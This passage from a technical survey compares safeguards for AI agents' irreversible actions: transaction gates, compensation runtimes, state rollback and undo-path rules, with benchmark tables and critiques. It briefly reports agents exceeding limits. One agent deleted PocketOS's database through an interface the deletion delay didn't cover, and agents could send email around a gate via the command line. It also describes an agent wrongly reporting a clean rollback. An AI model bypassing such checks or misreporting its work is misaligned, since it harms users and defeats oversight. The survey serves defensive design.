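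2. The agent books the flight, the hotel and the car, and receives real confirmation numbers. When it calls the email tool, it receives only a reply that the messages are in the queue.
3. Once no call is still running, the orchestrator, the program that runs the agent, seals the transaction. From then on the transaction may not read or change anything else. If a late call tries to add something, Atomix aborts the transaction.
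4. Atomix waits until earlier transactions that touch the same things have finished.
5. It checks whether anything the transaction read has changed since. It also runs the programmer's own final check, if there is one, such as a limit on the total price.
6. If everything is in order, Atomix sends the emails and the bookings become final. Otherwise it discards the emails and cancels the bookings.

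The fourth step depends on sealing, because Atomix can't work out what a transaction has to wait for until the transaction's list of resources is final. For each resource r, such as the travel budget, Atomix keeps a number called the frontier. The orchestrator may raise frontier(r) to e only when every transaction numbered below e that touches r has finished. A transaction numbered e may commit only if frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource on its list.

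Suppose the trip is transaction 7 and uses the travel budget, which transaction 5 is still changing. The budget's frontier can't go above 5, so the trip's emails wait. Transactions that don't use the budget can commit in the meantime, whereas a single lock on the whole system would delay them too.

If the car company refuses, the emails never leave the queue. The traveller still loses the 50-dollar hotel fee, which Atomix reports to the operator as residue. The gate also doesn't hide the bookings from the hotel and the airline, which see them as soon as the agent makes them.

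### What the Atomix tests found

Mohammadi and colleagues ran a GPT-4.1 agent on customer-service tasks from the retail part of the τ-bench benchmark. They made tool calls fail at random and counted a task as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving residue or duplicates. They compared Atomix with their own versions of other methods, including sagas and checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and runs the steps again.

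| Method | No faults (10 tasks) | 10% of calls fail (30 tasks) | 30% of calls fail (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Sagas | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| No protection | 50% | 27% | 0% |

At the 30 percent fault rate, the remaining methods also finished at most 7 percent of tasks cleanly. The 57 percent rate is close to the one in the first column, where the agent finished only six tasks in ten without any faults, so the model itself probably caused many of the remaining failures.

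The gap between Atomix and checkpoint replay is one task out of 30. In 114 attempts at the lower fault rate, there was also no clear difference, with 59 percent against 54 percent. Tests with GPT-5 on websites and Claude Sonnet 4 on desktop programs gave similar results for the two methods.

Atomix's advantage over weaker methods depends on how faults arrive. When faults came in bursts of three and affected about 12 percent of calls, Atomix finished 67 percent of tasks cleanly, compared with 60 percent for the unprotected agent. Because the faults were clustered, each task met fewer separate incidents, which left less for a recovery method to do.

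The case for gating rests on a different experiment, in which Atomix and checkpoint replay had clearly different results. In each trial, a workflow called an email tool and then had to abort. The experiment ran 100 trials for each of five causes: a failed tool, a timeout, outdated information, a veto by the final check, and a plan that the agent had tried in parallel with others and dropped. An email that reached the receiving server counted as a leak.

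| Method | Emails leaked, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-Confirm/Cancel, with code written for the email tool | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |
| Sagas | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails it was supposed to send, so Atomix didn't reach zero leaks by blocking everything. Checkpoint replay leaked after failed tools and timeouts because rerunning the steps resent the messages. Sagas leaked in every case except the veto because they sent the email immediately and couldn't compensate for it afterwards. The trip's saga avoids most of this danger by sending the emails last.

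Atomix was not the only method without a leak, since any method that holds the email until commit should prevent one. Mohammadi and colleagues claim that Atomix takes less work. An adapter took about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with about 50 for Try-Confirm/Cancel.

### Cordon checks the task as a whole

Atomix checks that earlier work has finished, but not whether the held action is a good idea. In one test, it committed all 22 transactions that broke a rule. When the programmer supplied a final check for that rule, it committed none of them.

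*Cordon* focuses on this final check. In its example, an agent investigating a system failure reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to the team. Each step looks reasonable, but the summary may carry the key into the message. Cordon records what the agent derived each result from, so it can trace the message back to the log.

Cordon puts local changes in a separate copy of the files and external actions in an outbox. It commits only if three conditions hold together:

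commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

- T, the whole task, is valid under the constraints C, which are the user's current intention, the agent's authority and the organisation's policy.
- E, the external effects, are all still in the outbox.
- W and D, the local writes and deletions, can still be undone.

The middle condition matters because validation is little use after the message has gone. If Cordon crashes during a release, it resends an action it has already dispatched only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. If it can't tell, it leaves the action for review, whereas an ordinary outbox relay would send the message again. Cordon's rule suits payments to a bank that can't recognise repeats, but it can leave a harmless email undelivered.

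In tests with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an unprotected agent committed a forbidden effect in all 45 risky workflows. Methods adapted from existing defences stopped 14, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. Its designers built the workflows by combining nine types of defence with five types of risk, so the result shows that Cordon covers the risks they had in mind, but an attacker might still find others.

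Cordon did not noticeably reduce the agent's success on ordinary tasks. The agent solved 90 percent of the harmless τ-bench tasks with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it. It solved every task from a second benchmark in both cases. When somebody approved every risky action, the average workflow took 31 seconds, up from 26.

### MemTX blocks actions based on unconfirmed notes

Agents that share a memory can act on each other's mistakes. Suppose one agent notes that order 841 qualifies for a refund, and another pays the refund before anyone has checked the note. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps such a note tentative until it passes checks on whether its source is reliable, whether it is still in date, whether it conflicts with other notes, and whether anyone has withdrawn the information behind it.

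The basic gate blocks every irreversible tool call while any tentative note that wasn't in the memory when the transaction began is still pending. This includes the agent's own notes, so the agent must commit or drop them before making such a call. A stronger gate, for transactions meant to affect the outside world, also requires the memory to contain at least one note that has passed the strictest checks.

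Li and colleagues tested MemTX and eight other methods with five language models. In 24 refund scenarios, MemTX never led to an irreversible action based on a wrong value, whichever model they used. Each of the other methods did so in 3 to 12 scenarios. In a broader set of 90 cases, MemTX allowed 93 to 98 percent of legitimate actions, about as many as the other methods.

It had the highest task success with four of the models. With the strongest, GPT-5.5, it completed 75.6 percent of the 90 cases. A version of Cordon that could also withdraw faulty notes completed 77.8 percent, but the difference is small enough to be chance. That version still caused harm in a quarter of the refund cases with GPT-5.5, so a better model evidently didn't remove the need for a gate.

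The main results come from the basic gate. The stronger gate has a loophole, because any fully checked note satisfies it, even one unrelated to the action. For example, a fully checked note about the office address could open the gate for a refund.

### When a later step needs the result

Holding back an action also delays its result, which a later step may need. Suppose the traveller needs a visa, and the application form asks for the receipt number of a fee paid by wire transfer. If Atomix holds the payment until the end, it returns a message that the payment is queued instead of a receipt number, so the program can't complete the form.

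The designer then has to release the payment early and treat it as the pivot, the step after which the task can't be undone. Any step that might fail and doesn't need the receipt should come before the payment. For example, the program could check the passport's expiry date and book the refundable flight before paying, but it can't find out beforehand whether the embassy will grant the visa.

A placeholder reply can also mislead the agent. If the model overlooks the word "queued", it may tell the traveller that the three colleagues have heard about the trip. If the transaction then aborts, the program never sends them the email, which would have been wrong, but the traveller has already been told that they know.

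### Actions that go out of date

The longer an action is delayed, the more its circumstances can change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to a single use and to the current state of the records. For example, if an agent is processing an invoice and the company blocklists the supplier before the agent acts, the approval no longer counts. *TomasuLLM* (2026), which runs an agent's likely next steps in advance, releases a step only after checking that the information it read is still current.

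A check that blocks an action after any change to a record can block actions that are still safe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans to promote a validated data snapshot. Before the agent acts, somebody may add a routine audit entry, or the snapshot may fail a new validation. Both events change the record's version number, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe.

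They compared three checks on 16 types of operation in a PostgreSQL database, with a second program changing the data at the worst moment.

| What the check looks for | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Trials completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in the system | 100% | 29.0% |
| A new version of the record | 80% | 38.1% |
| Whether the action's stated conditions still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

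Without a check, 45.5 percent of trials ended in an unsafe change. With any of the three checks, none of 3,520 trials did, as long as the conditions the programmers had stated covered the danger. The third check missed all five further dangers that those conditions did not cover. Stated conditions keep an agent productive, but they protect only against the dangers programmers include.

Atomix compares version numbers, so even a harmless change to something the trip agent has read would make it abort and retry. For the trip's emails, it would be better to check that all three bookings still exist and that their dates match the text of the emails.

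The system should also record version numbers itself. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number in the language model's request, 4.9 percent of decisions led to unsafe changes. In 44 percent of its requests, Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote a different number from the one it had read. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the check passed.

### Half-finished releases and late payments

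A gate can hold two irreversible actions until everything else has succeeded, but it can't then carry out both as a single step. If a traveller wants a flight and a concert ticket, both non-refundable, Atomix would buy one after the other, and the concert could sell out in between. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this limit because the sellers have no shared way to promise a sale before making it. If an action fails, Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which action went through.

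The designer can still choose which purchase to release first. If the two losses would be about equally bad, it should be the purchase more likely to fail, for the same reason that the car should come before the hotel.

A timeout before the release is also dangerous because the system may treat the step as finished when it isn't. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two agents that are each allowed one payment. One agent pays. The other sends its payment but gets no reply, so its controller treats the payment as failed and returns the allowance to the shared budget. The first agent uses that allowance to pay again, and then the missing payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments when they were allowed two.

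Under Zhu and Wang's rule, a payment with an uncertain outcome keeps counting against the budget until there is proof that it succeeded or can no longer take effect. If no proof arrives, the system writes off that part of the budget. This can leave money unused, but it prevents overspending. A gate should treat uncertain steps the same way. If the car request has timed out, the trip's emails have to wait until the program has confirmed whether there is a car.

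### Wrong labels and ways around the gate

A gate can hold back only the actions its designers have labelled correctly. The 300 leaked emails in the Atomix test came from a single wrong label. Mohammadi and colleagues also tried other mistakes in the adapters, with 200 trials of each. A missing compensation left 35 irreversible effects behind, and a description that omitted some of what a tool could change led to 66 broken rules. A description that was too broad did no damage but made transactions wait longer, so it is safer to list too much when a programmer is unsure what a tool can change.

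Labels can also become outdated, because MemTX marks each tool as reversible or irreversible only once. A refund, for example, may be easy to stop in the morning but final after it settles. The system can't always rely on agents to describe their own work either. In one group of tests, agents copied private information into a shared summary without declaring its source. All nine methods, including MemTX, failed every one of those cases with every model.

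A gate can't hold back an action that bypasses it. PocketOS lost its database this way, because Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions didn't cover the interface that the agent used. Similarly, an agent with command-line access may be able to send an email without using the email tool. Cordon therefore runs commands in an isolated environment that blocks network access by default, and refuses or flags tools whose effects it can't observe.

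## Compensation in AI agent runtimes

A gate can hold back the trip's emails, but the bookings take effect as soon as the agent makes them, so something has to cancel them if the task fails. In an ordinary saga, a programmer decides in advance which cancellation undoes which booking. An AI agent may use tools that nobody has paired with ones that undo them, in an order that nobody planned.

A common type of agent chooses one action, reads the result and then chooses the next. With five tools, each used at most once, it can produce 325 different sequences (5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120), and real agents also use tools repeatedly, so no programmer can write a recovery procedure for each sequence. Instead, the runtime, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, can log each call and later work backwards through the log. But it still needs information about which tool counteracts each call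 and what inputs that tool needs. This information can come from a language model, the tool's developer or a saved copy of the earlier state, and the main designs differ mostly in which of these they rely on.

Of the 435 works in the corpus of the survey *Always-On Agents*, 27 include rollback, compared with 269 on retrieving stored information, 200 on writing it and 66 on forgetting it. The corpus is only a selection of the work in the field. The 27 cover three different abilities: reverting a fact in the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an external effect such as a payment. The survey describes the last as rarer still, so probably far fewer than 27 systems could cancel a hotel booking. Benchmarks give developers little reason to add this ability. The survey notes that τ-bench, for example, checks whether an agent took the right action, but not whether it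 could trace and undo a wrong one.

### Asking the model for an undo action

In an early proposal, *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggested letting an agent act first and having a person check the result afterwards, because an outcome is often easier to judge than the code that produces it. They concede that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. Checking afterwards also requires a way to reverse actions whose results the person rejects.

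When a user wants to reverse a call to a web service, GoEX looks for the opposite call in a table called the reversion set. If the table has no entry, GoEX prompts the language model to write the opposite call, tries it, and records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as letting the model be "wrong at most once". Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the tools in it.

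Even one wrong compensation is too many if the action is a wire transfer. An entry that maps an action to its compensation can also work for one call and be wrong for the next. For example, a function that deletes Slack messages may take the number of messages to delete as an input. If an agent calls it to undo a message it sent but passes the wrong number, it could delete other people's messages too.

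For databases and files, GoEX can test an undo action before relying on it. The model writes the action, its opposite and a miniature version of the database, and GoEX runs both actions in an isolated container to check that the original contents return. The test uses few resources because it doesn't copy the real database. However, the same model writes all three parts, so the test may omit a detail the model has overlooked. For example, if the real database emails a receipt for every new order but the miniature doesn't, the test will pass even though deleting the order doesn't recall the email. GoEX can also use ordinary database transactions, or the version control system Git for files, which don't depend on the model's guess about how to undo an action.

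For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX limits which services the agent can reach. It searches the user's request for the names of services, so a request that mentions Slack gives the agent access to Slack but not to the user's bank. This limit doesn't stop an agent with access to email from writing to the wrong person. The paper presents a design and has no measurements of how often the model's undo actions worked.

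### Planning the compensations in advance

SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) looks for compensations before the agent takes its first action. The paper's example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne and back for at most $5,000. A language model drafts several itineraries, and the user picks one. SagaLLM then turns it into a saga of five bookings, each with its own cancellation. If a booking fails, the system cancels the earlier bookings that the failure affects and replans that part of the trip.

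Language models lose track of details in long conversations, so SagaLLM stores confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and prices outside the conversation. It also keeps a graph of which bookings depend on which others. If the flight to Berlin falls through, the graph shows that the Berlin hotel and the train to Cologne depend on it. A person can review the whole plan before the agent pays for anything, which isn't possible when an agent plans as it goes. But the plan covers only the problems the planner anticipated.

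In March 2025, Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four language models working alone, using four problems from REALM-Bench, a planning benchmark they had also written. In one problem, friends have to reach a wedding by 3:00, and at 1:00 an accident triples all driving times to and from the airport. Claude 3.7 failed to update one of the drives. DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport shortly after 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original schedule. The experiments make a good case for keeping a record of past events where the model can't rewrite it.

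Chang and Geng also write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, which seems too strong. OpenAI's o1 produced a schedule that brought everyone to the wedding by 2:40. For the drive from the airport, it counted the 10 minutes already driven and tripled the remaining 30, which gives 100 minutes. SagaLLM's own formula gives the same answer:

new driving time = time already driven + 3 × time remaining

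They object that o1 didn't check whether the car had already passed the accident, but its schedule worked, so this is a complaint about efficiency. The paper prints schedules by the other models but none by SagaLLM, and it reports no success rates. None of the four problems involved cancelling a real or simulated booking. "Compensation" in them means replacing timetable entries, so these results don't show how well SagaLLM cleans up after actions that have already taken effect.

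### Naming the counterpart of each tool

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, which appeared in May 2026, adds recovery to existing agents without needing a plan. It intercepts the agents' tool calls and errors.

1. Before a tool runs, RAC logs the call as pending. Afterwards it logs the result.
2. If the call fails and the cause looks temporary, RAC waits and tries again.
3. If that doesn't help, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job.
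4. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log and compensates for the completed calls, undoing later calls before the ones they depend on.
5. It gives the agent a summary of what failed and what it has undone, and the agent continues from there.

To find the counterpart of a tool, RAC can consult the agent's settings and the tool's own description. If neither names a counterpart, it asks a language model. The descriptions follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents find out what tools a server offers. The description of a flight booking tool, shortened here, contains one extra line for RAC:

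```
{
  "name": "book_flight",
  "description": "...",
  "inputSchema": { ... },
  "annotations": {
    "x-compensation-tool": "cancel_flight"
  }
}
```

The tool's developer has to write this line only once, and every agent that uses the tool through RAC can benefit. MCP already has standard hints for whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it, but *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out that those hints don't name an inverse.

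The line names the cancellation tool but not its inputs. To cancel the flight, RAC needs the confirmation reference from the airline's reply. A developer can specify where to find it. Otherwise, RAC has the model pick it out of the logged inputs and outputs, which is easier than having to find the right tool too. The line also omits prices and deadlines. A hotel's entry would name the same cancellation tool whether cancelling costs 50 dollars or the full price of the room.

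If the trip agent can't get a car from anyone, RAC rolls back everything, including the flight and the hotel, even if the traveller would be happy to take a taxi. Its designers leave partial compensation to future work.

The published pseudocode has two weaknesses that would matter with real companies. It marks a call that returns an error as failed, and the rollback is meant for completed calls. If the car company made the booking but its reply got lost, RAC would apparently leave the car booked. The rollback also stops at the first compensation that fails. If the hotel rejected its cancellation, RAC would report the error without cancelling the flight, even though that cancellation is free. Ordinary sagas have known remedies for both problems. The runtime can first find out what happened to the uncertain call, and it can continue with the other cancellations when one fails.

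### How RAC and SagaLLM compared

RAC's designers compared it with SagaLLM and a plain agent built in the LangGraph framework. They ran each problem three times, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast model from Google.

The first tests used customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. An agent succeeds if it completes the task or if it hands the customer to a human without leaving side effects. On the telecom tasks, such as repairing a customer's mobile data connection, the results for these two kinds of success differed greatly.

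| Telecom tasks | Succeeded | Completed the task | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 45% | 1% | 49,000 |
| SagaLLM | 100% | 2% | 100,000 |
| RAC | 99% | 99% | 176,000 |

SagaLLM nearly always declined the telecom task safely, which left nothing to clean up but also left the customer without mobile data. RAC's high completion rate probably isn't due to compensation, since cancelling steps doesn't by itself fix a phone. The RAC paper suggests that its recovery prompts may have kept the agent working on the problem. A plain agent with recovery instructions might have done just as well, but the paper reports results for one only on other tasks. On the airline and retail tasks, RAC and SagaLLM had almost the same success rates.

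In five planning problems from REALM-Bench, the task descriptions mentioned everything that could go wrong. Nearly every method solved them, and the methods differed mainly in how many tokens they used. When planning a family's Thanksgiving dinner, SagaLLM used 238,000 tokens and recorded 137 compensations. RAC used 9,000 tokens and no compensations, and the plain agent used 6,000 tokens. The results for this problem aren't entirely reliable, because one table reports that RAC succeeded in three out of three runs and another reports one out of three with the same model.

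The designers then wrote three problems with failures that the task description didn't mention. In two, an agent schedules jobs on machines that break down, temporarily or for good. In the third, it books unrelated flights for three people one after another, but the last booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the first two. The table shows successes out of three runs, with Gemini 2.5 Flash first and the stronger GPT-5.4 second.

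| Problem | Plain agent | Plain agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdowns | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Permanent breakdowns | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Group booking | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The group booking is the most direct test of compensation. RAC cleaned up in two of three runs with the small model and in none of three with GPT-5.4. Six runs are too few to show that stronger models are worse at this, because if the model made no difference, the two successes would both fall to the small model one time in five. The failed runs show that RAC can leave bookings behind even with only two flights to cancel. The paper also lists 15 compensations for the small model on this problem, so the agent probably booked and cancelled flights several times over, which would have been expensive at 50 dollars per cancellation.

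RAC's designers blame hallucinations for the cases where GPT-5.4 did worse. RAC is supposed to handle recovery without relying on the model, but in most of these tests it had the model find the compensations instead of using declared pairs. The designers tried hand-written pairs on the two machine problems but not on the group booking. The most useful experiment would have been to add an annotation naming the cancellation tool, which might have fixed the failures.

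With GPT-5.4, a plain agent with recovery instructions in its prompt did as well as RAC on all three problems. In this small sample, then, RAC had an advantage over a good prompt only with the weaker model. A log still lets someone check afterwards what the agent did and which calls remain.

SagaLLM's worst result came from an extra test on the permanent breakdowns, run without limits on tokens or planning rounds. It replanned ten times, used five million tokens and made about 34,000 needless compensations before it gave up. This was a single test, but it shows how compensation can itself become a problem. When an unexpected failure invalidates the plan, SagaLLM cancels work and makes a new plan, which fails in the same way. With real companies, every round could incur fees, so a limit on compensations seems as necessary as a limit on retries.

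Three of RAC's four authors work for WSO2, a software company that also publishes RAC's code. The team couldn't get SagaLLM's published code to run and got no reply from its authors, so they added a missing stage, changed the prompts and corrected errors in the code that SagaLLM generated. They have published the repaired version so others can check it, but the repairs may have caused some of SagaLLM's failures.

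### When RAC finds no counterpart

If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Its designers defend this with the example of a print command, which displays text and has no command to reverse it. Raising an error every time an agent printed something would disrupt normal work. But the same rule makes RAC treat sending an email as having no side effects, because there is no command to unsend it.

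Suppose the trip agent emails the three colleagues before it looks for a car. The car booking fails, and RAC cancels the hotel and the flight. RAC finds no compensating action for the email, skips it, and gives the agent a summary of a successful rollback. The agent may still notice the email earlier in the conversation, but the summary doesn't draw attention to it. The agent may well tell the traveller that everything is back to normal while three people are preparing for the trip. A failed compensation is less harmful in this respect because RAC at least reports it.

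The print example doesn't justify leaving the email out of the summary. RAC could let both tools run and, after a rollback, list them as calls it didn't undo. It is much easier for a reader to ignore a printed line in that list than to discover that an email is missing from it. RAC's designers suggest letting the user decide what to do with such tools, or having a model judge whether a tool has side effects, but they haven't tried either. Holding the email back, as Atomix does, would also work if somebody has labelled the tool correctly.

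Unlike RAC, Waghmare and Sufi's system treats an unknown tool as irreversible and asks for approval before the agent uses it. They also rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 that do more than read data, they rated 115 as irreversible and only 49 as having effects that the agent could undo exactly or compensate for within agreed limits. If these ratings are roughly right, an agent will often encounter tools for which RAC's assumption is dangerous.

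The ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again mostly with AI suggestions, 75 of 148 ratings stayed the same, 67 moved towards irreversible and six moved the other way. The review wasn't independent, but its results don't suggest that the ratings overstate irreversibility.

Their experiments also show that a declared counterpart can be wrong. The registry listed a Git command as a complete undo for saving a change, but when the change was part of an unfinished merge of two versions, the command didn't restore the merge's state. In another test, the agent created a database table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but destroyed the other person's row. A registry entry that only names the deletion tool can't include the condition that nobody else has used the table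 since.

The person approving an action is more likely to catch such a gap if they can see the recovery steps beforehand. *POLAR* (2026) derives a recovery sequence from a map of how the tools relate to each other and shows it before the action is approved. The approver can then consider whether deleting the table would still be right an hour later.

### Restoring saved state in cloud systems

STRATUS, an agent system that repairs faults in cloud services, refuses any action it can't undo. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) write in *STRATUS* that the main barrier to using such agents on live systems is the risk of making things worse. If an agent issues a destructive command, STRATUS either rejects it or replaces it with a recoverable one, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

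STRATUS doesn't need a specific undo command for most commands because platforms such as Kubernetes work from a description of the desired state. Kubernetes runs programs across many machines. An operator describes what should be running, such as three copies of a certain version of a program, and Kubernetes keeps making changes until the system matches. To undo a change, STRATUS only has to give Kubernetes the old description again. It saves the earlier state of each object on a stack and restores the objects in reverse order. The component that does this is called an agent, but it follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model to choose the steps.

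Each attempted repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands, and no other agent may change the system while it is running. Afterwards, STRATUS measures how badly off the system is:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of problem matters. After a repair, STRATUS undoes the changes if the severity is higher than before or the system has crashed. Otherwise, it keeps them. In one of the paper's examples, the severity rises from 12 to 18 during the repair and then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the changes. In another, a faulty program version raises the severity from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the changes and the severity returns to 15.

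Chen and colleagues prove that the severity between transactions never exceeds its starting value. Reading data doesn't change it, a repair that STRATUS keeps doesn't raise it, and an undo returns it to its earlier value. The proof assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly, which they acknowledge is hard for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems. The proof also doesn't cover what happens during a repair. The other agents don't see the severity of 30, but customers who can't load a page in those minutes will notice. The formula also leaves out some things of value. A repair that damaged old customer records might trigger no alert, so STRATUS would keep it unless its rules had blocked the command.

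The agent also performed much better when it undid failed repairs. Chen and colleagues tested three versions of the agent with GPT-4o on 13 simulated faults.

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Several attempts, without undoing the failed ones | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Several attempts, undoing each failed one first | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

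Retrying without an undo hardly helped, because each new attempt started with the unwanted changes left by the last one. The sample is small, but the difference is large and has a plausible explanation. The best other agent with the same model repaired six of the 13. On a second benchmark, STRATUS repaired nine of 18 faults (50 percent), compared with about 9 percent for the benchmark's own agent. That result is weaker evidence, because in eight of the problems STRATUS benefited from simulated faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected programs, whereas a wrong setting in a real system would remain after a restart.

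Agents still struggle to repair live systems. *SRE-Marathon* (September 2026), a benchmark in which faults keep arriving and overlap, tested ten methods with two language models, and the best score was 41.3 out of 100. The agents often located a fault but rarely repaired it in time, especially as the load increased. An undo lets an agent try again safely, but each further attempt takes time while other faults may be waiting.

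STRATUS works because a cloud platform can be restored to an earlier state. An agent can't restore an airline's systems this way, so *Planarian* (2026) treats local and remote changes differently. It takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated working environment and records how many remote tool calls the agent has made. To roll back, it first compensates for the later remote calls in reverse order, then restores the environment from the snapshot. If the cancellation succeeds, this avoids returning the agent to a point before the flight booking while the booking still exists. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which compares such systems, notes that Planarian still depends on compensations that "exist and succeed".

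## Requiring an undo path for every step of an agent's plan

RAC and Planarian start compensating after something has gone wrong, and by then the agent may have taken a step that has no compensation. An organisation can instead check the plan beforehand and refuse to start it unless every step has an undo path. How many plans this rules out depends on what counts as an undo path.

### Three versions of the rule

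Suppose a plan has steps T₁ to Tₙ. The world is in state s₀ before the plan starts and in state sᵢ after step Tᵢ.

- The strict version requires a tested inverse for every step. For each Tᵢ, somebody has tested a sequence of actions that leads from sᵢ back to sᵢ₋₁.
- The moderate version requires an undo path after every step. From each state that could exist after Tᵢ, including one left by a failure or a lost reply, a known sequence of actions leads to a state that the user has declared acceptable.
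- The permissive version lets some steps lack an undo path. The plan has to list these steps, keep their number below a set limit and place them after all the others, and somebody has to approve each one separately. Every other step must meet the moderate version.

Automated planning research has a formal counterpart to this requirement. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) study actions that can have several outcomes. They call an action weakly reversible if, after every outcome, some series of later actions could lead back to the starting state, and strongly reversible if the agent can be sure of getting back eventually. They also ask whether the agent can get back within a cost budget k.

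In their example, a shopping agent has an item in its cart and places the order. Returning a shipped item costs 10, and every other action costs 1. If the shop hasn't shipped the item, the agent can undo the order by cancelling it, searching for the item again and putting it back in the cart, at a cost of 3. If the shop has shipped it, the agent has to return it instead of cancelling, which raises the cost to 12. Neither figure is guaranteed, because the item may become unavailable just as the agent adds it to the cart, and then the agent has to search again. The worst-case cost has no limit because this could happen any number of times.

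The cost is unlimited only because the agent has to get back to a full cart. If the shopper accepts having no order and the money back, the agent can stop after the cancellation or the return, at a cost of at most 10. The practical difference between the strict and moderate versions is that an agent can sometimes reach a declared stopping place when it can't get back to the original state.

### Why the strict version forbids messages

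If the trip agent emails a colleague about the trip, an inverse would have to make the colleague forget about it. No later action can do that once the colleague has read the email, so nobody can have tested an inverse. Even before then, the agent usually can't delete the email because it doesn't control the colleague's mailbox. Under the strict version, an agent therefore can't send any message, including a correction or an urgent warning.

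Waghmare and Sufi list three requirements for restoring a state exactly. The system must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. A message that reaches its reader always fails the last requirement.

Taken literally, the strict version would confine an agent to its own computer, because every request to another company is a message, just as an email is. A flight booking gives the airline the traveller's name and dates, and cancelling the flight doesn't take that information back. Waghmare and Sufi therefore count a disclosure as irreversible if delivering the content is the purpose of the action. If the action only triggers a notification as a side effect, they rate it by whether the agent can reverse the main change. They acknowledge that another reviewer might draw the line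 elsewhere.

### Three plans put to the test

The table shows how the rule applies to the trip, the airline's five-stage renaming of its "price" column to "fare", and a plan to email 10,000 customers whom the airline charged twice.

| Plan | Strict | Moderate | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | Fails: the hotel keeps a fee, and the emails have no inverse | Passes if the emails come last and a correction is an acceptable remedy for a wrong one | Passes with the three emails listed, last and approved |
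| Database migration | Passes only if engineers keep the old column and have tested restoring it | Passes, because engineers can rebuild "price" from "fare" | Passes |
| Customer notification | Fails: the emails have no inverse | Passes if a correction is an acceptable remedy for every mistake that could happen | Passes if somebody approves the text and the recipients |

In the trip, the moderate version allows the 50-dollar fee because the traveller has declared that loss acceptable. If the emails come last and are correct, nothing needs to be undone, since the finished trip is also an acceptable state. But that step could also produce an email with the wrong date. If the traveller is content to send a correction, there is still a path to an acceptable state. If the email mentions a confidential meeting and could go to the wrong address, no correction would be enough, and the plan fails.

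The moderate version is only as strict as its list of acceptable states. If the list includes "whatever is left after the cancellations", any plan passes. The list should therefore come from the person who would bear the loss, and certainly not from the agent seeking approval for its plan.

The migration also shows a different weakness, in the strict version. Engineers could test an inverse by restoring a snapshot on a quiet test database, where it would bring back exactly the earlier state, but the same restore on the live database would erase every booking made since the snapshot. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem with files. Restoring the saved copy worked in all four tests where nobody had edited the file after the agent, but it erased the other person's work in all eight tests where somebody had. A procedure that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit in four of those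 eight tests. In the other four, both edits were on the same line, so it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. The merge never returned the file to its original state when there was later work to preserve, so it would fail the strict version even though it is the better procedure.

Suppose the migration also rounds the fares to whole dollars. Once engineers have deleted the old column and the last backup has expired, nobody can recover the cents. The plan then fails the moderate version of the requirement unless the airline accepts rounded fares. The permissive version allows the deletion as a single listed step at the end. Whoever approves the deletion can first ask the accounting department whether it still needs the exact amounts.

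The airline can recover from most failures in the customer notification. If the program stops after 4,000 emails, it can send the rest, and if the emails give the wrong refund date, it can send a correction. But if a fault shifts the mailing list by one row, each customer receives somebody else's name and payment details, and no later email can undo that. The airline can prevent this by leaving personal details out of the emails, and the plan then passes the moderate version.

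Under the permissive version, the limit on irreversible steps has to reflect how much each step does. A limit on tool calls would count a mailing to 10,000 people as one step if it took a single call. Zhu and Wang let the limit count units such as disclosures to a particular recipient. Their system reserves part of the limit before sending an action, so several agents working at once can't jointly exceed it.

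*Parallax* (2026), a security design for agents, comes close to the permissive version. It saves the current state before the agent overwrites or deletes a file, changes a configuration or writes to a database. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the system, where a saved copy doesn't help.

### What a plan has to declare

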